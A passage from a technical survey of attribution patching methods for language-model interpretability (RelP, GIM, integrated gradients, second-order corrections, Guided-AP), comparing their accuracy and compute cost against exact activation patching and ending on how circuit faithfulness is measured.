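| GELU or SiLU, which multiply $x$ by a factor that depends on $x$ | Identity rule | The factor | All eight |
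| Linear layer | 0-rule, ε-rule or γ-rule | Nothing, under the 0-rule | All eight (0-rule) |
| Attention | AH-rule | The attention weights | None |
| Multiplicative gate in an MLP | Half-rule | Half of the product | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |

The LN-rule corrects the score in the earlier example, where a patch changed the stream from (10, 0) to (6, 8) and the plain score was 0. Both vectors have length 10, so the divisor is constant, as the rule assumes, and the rule gives the true effect of −4. It is less accurate when a patch changes the stream's length.

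The identity rule is exact when the replacement input is zero. GELU outputs 1.95 for an input of 2, so changing the input to 0 changes the output by −1.95. The rule estimates −1.95, while the ordinary gradient estimates −2.17. But if a patch raises the input from −4 to 2, the factor the rule holds constant is about 0.00003, so the rule estimates almost no change, as does the gradient, although the output rises by 1.95.

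RelP as a whole has the same limitation. Its coefficients depend on the run that receives the patch and not on the replacement activation, so they can't reflect where the patch is going. Nor does the conserved total carry over, since it applies to $a\cdot\rho$ and not to $\delta\cdot\rho$. The case for RelP is therefore mostly empirical. These are its Pearson correlations with patch effects on IOI, with the change from plain attribution patching in brackets:

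| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.968 (+0.215) | 0.962 (−0.017) | 0.992 (+0.797) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.884 (+0.213) | 0.982 (+0.021) | 0.993 (+0.442) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.853 (+0.113) | 0.965 (+0.504) | 0.956 (+0.950) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.898 (+0.170) | 0.986 (+0.005) | 0.967 (+0.460) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.874 (+0.179) | 0.903 (+0.024) | 0.948 (+0.447) |
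| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.922 (+0.238) | 0.965 (+0.032) | 0.981 (+0.264) |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.549 (+0.319) | 0.569 (+0.174) | 0.622 (+0.151) |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.769 (+0.378) | 0.956 (+0.014) | 0.952 (+0.042) |

RelP does better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and uses the same amount of compute. The median for MLP outputs rises from 0.50 to 0.96. Much of this rise may come from the first MLP layer, where the plots show that RelP corrects the estimate. Results for Qwen2-7B improve too, but its residual stream value of 0.549 is still too low to rely on without patching.

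The experiments apply the rules together, so it's unclear which one contributes most to the correction. The LN-rule is probably not the whole explanation, because Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 and found errors about as large as before.

Leaving out the AH-rule was sensible for this purpose, because the rule treats attention weights as constants in the backward pass. With the rule, no gradient would reach the queries and keys, and they would all score zero. But RelP as tested sends an ordinary gradient through the softmax, so saturated attention can still cause errors. The query-key fix addresses that step, so combining it with RelP looks worth trying.

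### Aiming at a joint effect

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) also holds the LayerNorm divisor constant, but Edin and colleagues want the score to reflect the effect of changing several interacting parts together.

Their main new idea concerns attention weights that replace each other. The forward pass stays the same, but before computing the gradient they divide the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and take the softmax again. This makes the weights more even. In the earlier example, [0.495, 0.495, 0.01] becomes about [0.467, 0.467, 0.066]. Using the new weights in the usual softmax derivative gives these estimates:

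| Scores lowered by 5 | True effect | Plain estimate | With temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | −0.010 | −0.025 | −0.155 |
| First and second | −0.590 | −0.050 | −0.310 |

The estimate gets much better for the joint change but much worse for the single change. A researcher who compares GIM with single-component patches should expect GIM to lose accuracy in cases like this.

GIM also divides the gradient by two wherever the model multiplies two activations: queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two halves of a gated MLP. In the earlier example of replacing an input of 3 with 0, the plain estimate was twice the true change of −180, so halving corrects it exactly. If a patch instead removes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that input, the true change is $-180(2\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2)$, the plain estimate is $-360\varepsilon$ and the halved one is $-180\varepsilon$,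 so the halved estimate is closer only if the patch removes more than half of the input. When the replacement is 2.7, halving turns a nearly correct estimate of −36 into −18.

Halving the gradient is also wrong when only one factor in a product changes. If a patch alters a value vector but not the attention weights, the plain gradient through their product is exact, but GIM halves it. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse for a single component.

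An ablation removed each of GIM's three changes in turn, though it tested scores for input tokens instead of components. For Gemma-2 2B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the measure was the average share of the model's output lost as tokens were removed in order of score. Full GIM reached 0.59. This fell to 0.09 without halving, 0.37 without the constant divisor, and 0.53 with the ordinary softmax instead of the temperature-adjusted one. Most other models and datasets show the same order, so the temperature seems to contribute least. GIM takes about as much compute as plain attribution patching.

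### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the starting point with its average over the whole patch. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla_a M(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt$$

The estimate approaches the exact patch effect as the number of points grows. In the sigmoid example, taking the gradient at the middle of each of four steps gives the slopes at 5, 3, 1 and −1. Their average is 1.113, and multiplying by δ = −8 gives −8.90, an error of just over 1%.

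This estimates a patch effect only if a single component moves along the path while the rest of the input context stays fixed. Each component therefore needs its own path. With $S$ points per path and $N$ components, that takes $SN$ forward and $SN$ backward passes per prompt.

The version that takes less compute moves everything along one shared path and needs only $S$ passes of each kind, however many components there are. Hanna and colleagues introduced it for edges under the name EAP-IG. Its scores measure something different from separate-path scores. Suppose the metric is the product of two components, $A\times B$, and the patch raises both from 0 to 1. Patching either alone has no effect, and integrated gradients with separate paths correctly gives 0 for each. On the shared path, the gradient with respect to $A$ equals $B$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each component scores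 0.5, half of their joint effect.

That division can be an advantage, because it would give nonzero scores to two redundant components that single patches miss. But a shared-path score can differ from a patch effect even without approximation error, and adding more points won't remove that difference.

EAP-GP, a 2025 variant, addresses saturation by replacing the straight path with one that follows the gradients away from flat regions. For a single component, the integral is the same along every path between the same two activations, so a better path can only reduce the number of points needed to estimate it. When many components change together, the path also affects how the joint effect is divided among them.

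### Adding the second-order term

The earlier error formula suggests another correction, which is to compute the quadratic term and add it to the score:

$$\nabla_a M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H(a)\,\delta$$

The Hessian $H$ is too large to write out for a long activation, but Zhang and Wang need only its product with δ. The software computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result. This second backward pass gives $H\delta$, a Hessian-vector product.

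A quadratic approximation can be inaccurate for a large patch. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides δ into $K$ equal steps, recomputes the gradient and the Hessian-vector product at the start of each, and adds up the results. The bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/K^2$, while the compute required grows in proportion to $K$.

The sigmoid shows how much the number of steps can matter. The integrated gradients here use the middle of each step:

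| Estimate | Patch from 6 to −2 | Patch from −2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −8.78 | 8.78 |
| Plain score | −0.20 | 8.40 |
| Second order, one step | −0.98 | 33.99 |
| Second order, five steps | −9.20 | 9.07 |
| Integrated gradients, four steps | −8.90 | 8.90 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | −8.81 | 8.81 |
| Exact recomputation of the sigmoid | −8.78 | 8.78 |

One second-order step barely improves the estimate when taken from the flat end of the curve. From the other end, it turns a good estimate into one almost four times too large, because it extrapolates as if the slope would keep rising. Five second-order steps take ten backward passes, as many as ten-step integrated gradients, which is more accurate here.

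A single step does much better than this on typical components in real models. It reduces the median error from 45.4% to 13.6% for the residual stream of Pythia-410M, and from 45.6% to 15.7% for whole MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Fourteen models and tasks

Zhang and Wang's main comparison covers the heads that matter most in fourteen model-task combinations, with 35 to 280 prompts each. The tasks are IOI, factual completion, and "greater than", where the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The corrupted prompts swap the names in IOI and replace the token at position 3 with a random one in the other tasks. The metric is the log probability of the correct next token.

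They patched every head and took the five with the largest effects. The error is the average absolute gap between score and patch effect for those five, divided by the range of the true effects. The table gives nine of the fourteen combinations, with integrated gradients computed separately for each head:

| Model and task | Plain | Second order, one step | Second order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points | GIM |
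|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% | 54.71% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% | 34.07% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% | 24.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run | 30.56% |
| GPT-2 small, greater than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% | 41.35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater than | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% | not run | 21.17% |
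| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% | 75.07% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% | 77.68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | not run | 89.50% |

The five-step correction reduces the error in every case, by 82% for Llama-3.1-8B on IOI. When each method uses ten backward passes per head, the correction ties with integrated gradients on seven of nine combinations and does better on two.

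On IOI in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches there are too large for a quadratic approximation, as in the sigmoid patch from −2 to 6. In a separate test on the same model and task, using replacement activations from other prompts, one step lowered the median error over heads from 13.3% to 8.5%. The correction can therefore reduce the error for the typical head while increasing it for the most important heads.

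Integrated gradients with a separate path for each head should converge to the measured patch effect, yet it leaves an error of 63.91% on factual prompts in Pythia-410M. The five-step correction, a different calculation, leaves almost the same error. On IOI in that model, going from 10 points to 35 raised the error of integrated gradients from 17.26% to 18.47%. The measured patch and the integrated path may not have been quite the same intervention, or some other problem may keep the error from falling further. The large errors that remain on factual prompts are therefore weak evidence that the corrections fail there.

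One of the combinations missing from the table is also hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang highlight a fall from 7.41% to 0.62% for Gemma-2-2B on "greater than", but they say that the task doesn't suit Gemma, whose tokenizer splits two-digit numbers.

The corrections change the sizes of scores more than their order. With one second-order step, Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs of heads in the right order, went from 0.568 to 0.567 for GPT-2 small on IOI and from 0.719 to 0.734 for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts. The top of the ranking can improve more. For GPT-2 small on "greater than", the five highest-scoring heads included 70.1% of the true top five with plain scores and 83.2% with five second-order steps.

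GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 combinations where Zhang and Wang tested it. They explain that its designers wanted faithful circuits built from edges, not accurate scores for single heads. The softmax temperature and the halving described above support this explanation, since either can move a score away from the effect of a single patch.

Yet GIM did better than plain attribution patching in a smaller comparison by Zhang and Wang, which used 20 prompts on Pythia-410M. Its error for attention heads was 2.6%, against 4.4% for plain attribution patching and 1.0% for one second-order step. These figures appear to be medians over all heads, so GIM may improve the estimates for typical heads but still be inaccurate for the heads with the largest effects.

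The smaller comparison also gives 2.9% for AtP\*, but it probably didn't test the method Kramár and colleagues proposed. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version, which they describe as linearizing the softmax, whereas the original recomputes it exactly. They also list it as needing the same compute as plain attribution patching, although GradDrop needs many backward passes.

### When is it cheaper to patch?

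The next table converts the compute requirements into forward passes for one prompt pair, counting a backward pass as two. $N$ is the number of heads and $L$ the number of layers. The counts for the second-order corrections are based on Zhang and Wang's algorithm, which uses one forward and two backward passes per step.

| Method | Forward passes | 144 heads (GPT-2 small) | 1,024 heads (Llama-3.1-8B) |
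|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching, RelP or GIM | about 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Query-key fix | under 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GradDrop, reusing results | $L+5$ | 17 | 37 |
| Integrated gradients, shared path, ten points | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| **Exact patching** | $N+2$ | 146 | 1,026 |
| Second order, one step per head | $5N$ | 720 | 5,120 |
| Second order, five steps per head | $25N$ | 3,600 | 25,600 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points per head | $30N$ | 4,320 | 30,720 |

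The methods listed above exact patching take less computation than exact patching when there are more than a few dozen components to score. But RelP's largest gains are for whole MLP layers, which are few enough to patch directly unless the researcher wants a separate score for each position in a long prompt.

Every method below exact patching in the table takes more compute than the measurement it approximates. Sharing the forward pass and the first backward pass among all heads would lower the one-step correction to about $2N$, which is still more than $N$. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for models of 8 billion parameters or more, at about 25 GPU-days per task, and present Hessian-vector products as the only practical second-order correction at that scale. By the table's count, exact patching would take about a thirtieth as long as integrated gradients, or roughly 20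 GPU-hours. Zhang and Wang must have run those patches, because they calculate their errors by comparing every score with a measured effect.

They also suggest that one Hessian-vector product can correct all heads at once. Let $v$ contain the patch directions of all the components. The part of the result that belongs to component $i$ is

$$\delta_i\cdot(Hv)_i = \delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

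Only the first term would appear if $i$ were patched alone. The sum contains the interactions between $i$ and every other component, the same mixing that occurs on a shared path. In the example with $A\times B$, the batched correction gives each component 0.5, although patching either one alone has no effect.

These interactions can be much larger than the heads' own terms. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) compared the two on IOI in Qwen3-8B in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. For the median head, the square root of the summed squared interactions was 5.8 times the head's own term when 32 heads were included, and 77 times when all 1,152 were.

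Giving the patch directions random signs makes the interactions cancel on average, but the remaining noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of products. Reducing the noise to the size of the median head's own term would take about 6,000 (77²) products, while computing the terms one head at a time takes 1,152.

Some of Zhang and Wang's reported times make sense only for the batched version. For example, they give 5.8 seconds for second-order scores on all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small over 100 examples, which would require more than three million Hessian-vector products without batching. Such times don't measure how long an accurate correction for each edge takes.

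The later study by Zhang and colleagues includes a direct test of running time. They scored all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B and corrected only the 256 with the largest plain scores. They did this for three layers and 30 groups of prompts per task. The error here is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute patch effect. In the agreement task, the model must supply a verb that matches its subject.

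| Method | Error on IOI | Seconds per layer | Error on agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 | 1.404% | 0.29 |
| Second order, one step, 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 | 1.029% | 18.76 |
| Second order, five steps, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 | 0.928% | 169.68 |
| Integrated gradients, four points, 256 neurons | 1.313% | 73.76 | 0.924% | 73.33 |
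| Exact patches of the highest-scoring neurons | 1.292% | 2.61 | 0.909% | 1.67 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 | 0% | 69.23 |

Exact patches had lower error than any of these corrections and took a small fraction of the time. The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching the entire layer. The gap was wider on factual prompts, where the five-step correction took 169 seconds and patching the whole layer took 53.

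These times imply that one second-order step takes as long as 8 to 19 exact patches. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured a ratio of about 15 for attention heads. Part of the gap arises because the software ran the patches in batches but the Hessian-vector products one at a time. Better batching would narrow the gap but probably not reverse it, because each component still needs its own backward pass, which takes at least about as long as a forward pass. A researcher who doubts a few hundred scores would do better to patch those components than to correct the estimates.

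A second-order correction could still save computation when the same neuron needs many replacement values, such as those from dozens of corrupted prompts. A neuron's activation is a single number, so the second derivative with respect to it is also a single number, and it doesn't depend on the replacement value. One Hessian-vector product would serve every replacement, while exact patching needs a new run for each. At the measured speeds, the correction would be faster than patching after roughly 8 to 19 replacements. But it improves accuracy little if the researcher scores neurons after their nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang found that one second-order step there lowered the median error in Pythia-2.8B only from 6.2% to 6.1%.

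## How can a limited number of exact patches be used best?

Patching a doubtful component usually takes less time than correcting its score, so the practical problem is choosing which components to patch. The measured effects can also provide information about unpatched components.

### Patching from the top down

The standard procedure is to score every component with attribution patching, sort the components by absolute score, and patch them one at a time, starting with the largest. Each measured effect replaces that component's estimate. Kramár and colleagues call this verification.

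Verification removes false positives, because a component with an inflated score uses one patch and then drops off the list. Inflated scores can be common. Syed and colleagues found a weak relationship between edge scores and measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line suggested that the scores were about twice as large as the effects. For the most extreme edge, the metric curved away from its initial slope as the patch grew. These errors don't affect the final result for edges that the researcher patches.

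False negatives remain because the researcher stops before reaching them on the list. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, for example, has the seventh-largest effect on IOI but only the 27th-largest score. According to Zhang and Wang, the 20 highest-scoring heads include 19 of the true top 20, and the 26 highest-scoring heads include 25 of the true top 26. Head 4.11 is the missing one both times, so patching the 27th head as well would confirm the whole true top 26. But someone who stops at 20 cannot tell from the results that an important head is missing.

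Kramár and colleagues compare methods by the total number of passes needed to confirm the $K$ components with the largest true effects. Confirming the true top 20 in this example takes 4 + 27 = 31 passes per prompt pair, while a perfect ranking would need 20. A researcher can't use this measure to decide when to stop, because calculating it requires the true effect of every component.

The measure is also strict, since one badly ranked component can account for most of the passes. For Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues therefore also counted the passes needed to confirm 90% of the top $K$. They tested neurons on the Barcelona prompt and parts of attention heads on an IOI prompt, and found that AtP\* misses only a small minority of the important components. AtP\* is less attractive when the researcher wants only the top few components, because its GradDrop step needs extra backward passes.

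### How large could a missed effect be?

Kramár and colleagues also describe a check on the components that remain unpatched. It uses the random-subset estimate described earlier:

1. Set aside the components with the highest scores.
2. Patch random subsets of the rest, and estimate each component's effect from the subsets with and without it.
3. Test whether the true effect could still be as large as some threshold $\theta$.

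Most significance tests try to reject the hypothesis that there is no effect. This one tries to reject the hypothesis that the effect is at least $\theta$. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar i_+ - \bar i_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/m_+ + s_-^2/m_-}}$$

where $\bar i_+$, $s_+$ and $m_+$ are the mean effect, standard deviation and number of the subsets with the component, and $\bar i_-$, $s_-$ and $m_-$ are the same quantities for the subsets without it. A large $t$ means that the estimated effect is well below $\theta$, considering how noisy it is. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, turns $t$ into a p-value.

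Suppose 60 subsets include a component and 1,940 don't. The standard deviation is 0.1 in both groups, and the means differ by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.013. For $\theta = 0.05$, $t$ is 2.3 and the p-value is about 0.013, so an effect of 0.05 or more is unlikely.

To rule out a missed effect of size $\theta$ or larger, the test must reject, for every remaining component, the hypothesis that its effect is at least $\theta$. The overall p-value is therefore the largest individual p-value. It needs no adjustment for the number of components, because if some component does have an effect of at least $\theta$, the combined test errs only if it rejects the hypothesis for that component, which is already improbable. The smallest $\theta$ that the test can reject is an upper confidence bound on the largest missed effect.

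The drawback is that noise in any one component can keep the bound high. Among a million components with no effect, the largest difference between the two means will typically be about five standard errors, and the bound must be higher than that. More runs lower the bound, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of their number.

Kramár and colleagues tried the check after setting aside the 1,024 components that AtP\* ranked highest. In one case, a sizeable missed effect showed up in the bound fairly early. In another case, which averaged over many prompt pairs and had no large missed effect, the bound kept falling with more runs. There the check took much less computation than patching 1,024 components on every pair, because each subset can use a different pair.

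The test is reliable only if effects roughly add. Pairwise interactions shift a component's estimate by their sum times $p$, the probability of including each component in a subset. Suppose a component has an effect of 0.10 and its interactions sum to −3. With $p = 0.03$, the expected difference is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, and with enough runs the test would give a high-confidence bound far below the true effect. With $p = 0.01$, the expected difference is 0.07. Repeating the check with a different $p$ is a useful precaution, because a large change in the result suggests interactions.

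Patching many heads together can have a very different effect from the sum of their individual effects. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) patches single heads in models with 8, 4 and 1.7 billion parameters. The individual effects sum to 2.5, 1.7 and −0.4, apparently on a scale where additive effects would sum to about 1. The random subsets contain only 1% to 3% of the components, so interactions should affect them less, but these results are a good reason not to assume additivity.

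The test also assumes that the subset effects are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues thought this mostly held, and they suggest a bootstrap test as a more reliable but slower alternative. Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound applies only to the average effect of patching one component alone. A head that responds to a single name in the IOI prompts can have a large effect on prompts containing that name but a small average effect. Two heads that can replace each other can also both have effects below the bound when each is patched alone.

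### Can the scores reveal which components to check?

Ranking by absolute score finds components that look important. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score to find components whose estimates look wrong:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a M\cdot\delta|}$$

The reliability score is the size of the quadratic error term divided by the size of the backward score. If it is close to 0, the first term that the linear estimate omits is small. If it is close to 1, that term is as large as the estimate and could double or cancel it. For head 4.11 the score is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use, so it flags a head that ranking by size puts too low.

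Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M to see how well it detects scores with a relative error above 50%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70. The threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad scores, but only 36% of the flagged scores were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of scores were bad overall, so a flagged score was a little over twice as likely to be bad as a randomly chosen one. Detection was much better for components with larger patches. When they divided the components into quarters by patch size, the area was above 0.97 in every quarter except the one with the smallest patches.

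Some flags are false alarms, as the saturated sigmoid shows. The patch from 6 to −2 has a reliability score of 4.0, and its actual error is 44 times the size of the backward score. The reverse patch has a reliability score of 3.0, but its error is only 5% of the backward score because higher-order terms cancel nearly all of the large quadratic term.

Zhang and Wang use the reliability score to flag components, then correct only those with a Hessian-vector product. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with a threshold of 0.1, this gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, using 28% of the compute. The right threshold seems to depend on the components. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components in one test but only 7% in another test on Pythia-410M, where correcting them lowered the median error by just 10.1%. The test with 40% flagged included many neurons, which may explain the difference.

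The saving is also doubtful. The reliability score contains $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, and the correction is half of that, so a researcher who has calculated one can get the other with almost no extra work. The 28% seems to leave out the computation needed for the reliability scores. Like the correction, these scores mix in interactions between heads when calculated in a batch, and take longer than patching when calculated separately for each head. An exact patch also reveals the actual error, so there is little reason to calculate a component's reliability score just to decide whether to patch it.

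### Correcting many estimates from a small sample

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses the score errors found by exactly patching some components to correct the scores of the rest. On a single prompt, the errors for many components tend to have the same sign. If the scores in a small sample are typically 0.02 too low, adding 0.02 to all the others should help.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, one layer at a time, with 256 patches for the 14,336 neurons in a layer:

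1. Sort the neurons by absolute score, divide them into eight equal groups and patch eight random neurons from each, 64 in total.
2. Subtract each backward score from the measured effect to get its error, and take the median of the 64 errors.
3. Patch the 192 highest-scoring neurons outside the sample.
4. Add the median error to the score of every unpatched neuron.

The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, the median is 0.02 but the mean is 0.116, and using the mean would make most of the estimates worse. In the IOI test with a sample of 64, using the median reduced the error by 17.3%, compared with 5.0% for the mean.

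The comparison method uses the same running time to patch the highest-scoring neurons and leaves the other scores unchanged. The table shows results for 100 groups of prompts per task. Relative error is again the total absolute error divided by the total absolute patch effect.

| Task | Error reduction from Guided-AP at equal running time | Relative error with Guided-AP | Seconds per layer | Top-down patches needed for 1% error | Seconds per layer |
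|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.4% | 0.94% | 2.08 | 2,416 | 16.37 |
| Factual completion | 26.2% | 1.20% | 1.30 | 5,664 | 21.84 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 19.9% | 0.71% | 1.25 | 32 | 0.43 |

Guided-AP reaches an error of 1% nearly eight times faster than ordinary verification on IOI, but it is slower on agreement and does not reach 1% on factual completion. With the same 256 patches per layer, Guided-AP reduced the error by 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

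These gains come mainly from the thousands of unpatched neurons. Both methods found the ten largest effects almost perfectly, and adding one constant to all the unpatched scores can't change their order unless the researcher ranks them by absolute value. Guided-AP therefore helps a researcher who needs accurate scores for a whole layer, but does little for one who only wants a shortlist.

The total error that Guided-AP removes, compared with spending the same number of patches on verification alone, is

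$$H - E - C$$

Here $H$ is the improvement from the best possible shift, $E$ is the loss from estimating that shift with a small sample, and $C$ is the improvement lost by using some patches on the sample instead of on high-scoring components. The method fails when the errors aren't mostly in one direction, because $H$ is then small. In Gemma, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in only 43% to 51% of prompt-layer combinations. The method can still help when the majority is smaller, and Guided-AP did better than verification on at least 96 of the 100 groups for each task.

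Estimating the shift from a sample also fails if the sample is unrepresentative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the highest-scoring neurons, which are measured anyway during verification, the error nearly doubled on IOI and rose by 80% on agreement. High-scoring neurons have different errors from the rest, so the verification results can't replace the random sample.

### Errors that recur across prompts

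A component's error also tends to recur on other prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues tested this on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by splitting 50 groups of calibration prompts in half. For each model and task, they had patched 87 to 137 heads in both halves, and those heads' errors correlated at 0.57 to 0.81 between the halves. Guided-AP uses this information either to choose which heads to patch on later prompts or to correct each head's average effect.

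Choosing which heads to patch requires the size of each head's error, while correcting the average error also requires the sign. Suppose a head's error is +0.1 on half of the prompts and −0.1 on the other half. Its average error is zero, so there is nothing to correct on average, but it is still a good head to patch because its score is wrong on every prompt.

To correct the averages, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 patches on the calibration prompts, covering 10% to 28% of the heads. They added each covered head's mean error to its average backward score over 100 new groups of prompts, without patching anything on the new prompts. They left the other heads' averages uncorrected.

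| Model | Task | Heads with calibration patches | Change in the error of average effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | IOI | 121 of 1,152 | +5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Factual completion | 145 of 1,152 | −75% |
| Qwen3-8B | Agreement | 265 of 1,152 | −19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IOI | 163 of 784 | +52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual completion | 141 of 784 | −79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 217 of 784 | −25% |

The gains on factual completion are large and clear, but those on agreement could be due to chance. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction made the averages much worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they patched the highest-scoring heads on each calibration prompt, and a head's errors on the prompts where it scores high may differ from its errors on other prompts. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true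 error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but one of 0.25 leaves 0.15.

Using past errors to choose which heads to patch also had mixed results. With 16 patches per prompt and compute projected to 10,000 prompts, it lowered the error on IOI in Qwen3-8B by 12% compared with ordinary verification using the same total compute. It raised the error by 20% on factual completion in that model and by 29% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual completion, the highest-scoring heads already have the largest errors, so there is little to gain from learning where the errors are.

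Calibration takes time, so neither use is worthwhile on a small set of prompts. At 100 prompts, ordinary verification did better in every setting. Where the correction of averages helped, it took about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the setup time, which included fixed steps such as loading the model. In one setting, the 1,600 calibration patches took only 14 seconds, so a researcher who already has the model loaded might benefit with fewer prompts.

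### A budget for 1,000 heads and 100 prompt pairs

Suppose a researcher wants the average effect of each of 1,000 heads over 100 prompt pairs. Patching every head on every pair takes 100,200 forward passes, including the two initial runs for each pair. The plan below takes about 6% of that compute, counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

| Step | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Compute backward scores for all heads on all pairs | 400 |
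| Patch 1% of δ for 20 heads on one pair, to check the code | 20 |
| Patch the 30 heads with the highest average absolute scores on all pairs | 3,000 |
| Patch each of the other 970 heads on one randomly chosen pair | 970 |
| Patch the 20 of those heads with the largest measured effects on the other 99 pairs | 1,980 |
| **Total** | **6,370** |

The 970 single patches are meant to find false negatives. A head with a large effect on most pairs will probably stand out even if its backward score is near zero. Kramár and colleagues use a similar method as a baseline, alternating between patching every unverified component on one new prompt pair and fully measuring the components with the largest average effects so far.

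Patching random subsets of heads would be no better here than patching heads individually. Suppose the effects of the 970 heads on any one pair vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. After 1,000 subset runs, the standard error for each head is about $\sqrt{970\times0.02^2/1000}$, which is also 0.02. Patching each head once therefore gives about the same precision without assuming that effects add. Subsets become worthwhile when there are many more components than runs, as with millions of neurons.

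One patch per head can still miss a head that matters on only a few pairs. A second round on different pairs would take another 970 passes and is probably a better use of them than verifying ten more high-scoring heads. The plan leaves out Guided-AP's learned corrections because they gave no net benefit in the tests with as few as 100 prompts.

Before following any such plan, the researcher should estimate how long a full sweep would take. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues needed about 0.009 seconds per patch for factual prompts on an H100 GPU. At that speed, all 100,000 patches would take about 15 minutes, and running them all would be simplest. If each head needs a separate score at each of 14 positions, the full sweep would take more than three hours, and choosing patches carefully would start to save useful time.

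## Which approach finds more faithful circuits?

Neither approach always finds the more faithful circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, patching each edge exactly gives better circuits than edge attribution patching, but in a newer model several backward methods clearly beat exact patching. Exact patching probably does worse there, despite having no estimation error, because it measures the effect of removing each edge alone, while a circuit leaves out thousands of edges at once.

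### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to build a circuit is to keep the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores, which amounts to setting a threshold. This can keep edges that have no path to the output. For example, if the edge from head A to head B scores 5 and the edge from B to the output scores 1, a threshold of 2 keeps the first edge and drops the second. A's signal then stops at B, so the higher-scoring edge contributes nothing and the software prunes it.

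Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search instead. The search starts with only the output node. At each step, it considers the unused edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit and adds the one with the largest absolute score, along with the component that edge comes from. In the example, the search can add the edge from A to B only after adding the edge from B to the output. Every component therefore has a path to the output, but some may lack a path from the input, and pruning removes those. The greedy search gave more faithful circuits than taking the top $n$ edges.

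Using absolute scores keeps edges that work against the behaviour, such as those from the negative name movers. Selecting only high positive scores would give a circuit that does the task better but leaves out part of how the model works.

To test a circuit's faithfulness, the researcher corrupts every edge outside it. If $i_e$ is 1 for an edge $e$ in the circuit and 0 for any other edge, component $v$ receives

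$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\big]$$

Here $z'_u$ is the output of component $u$ on the corrupted prompt, and $z_u$ is its output in the current run. The current output can differ from the clean one because $u$ may have received some corrupted inputs.

### The faithfulness score

The test produces a value of the metric $M$, such as a logit difference. To compare tasks, researchers rescale it:

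$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M(\text{circuit}) - M(\text{fully ablated model})}{M(\text{full model}) - M(\text{fully ablated model})}$$

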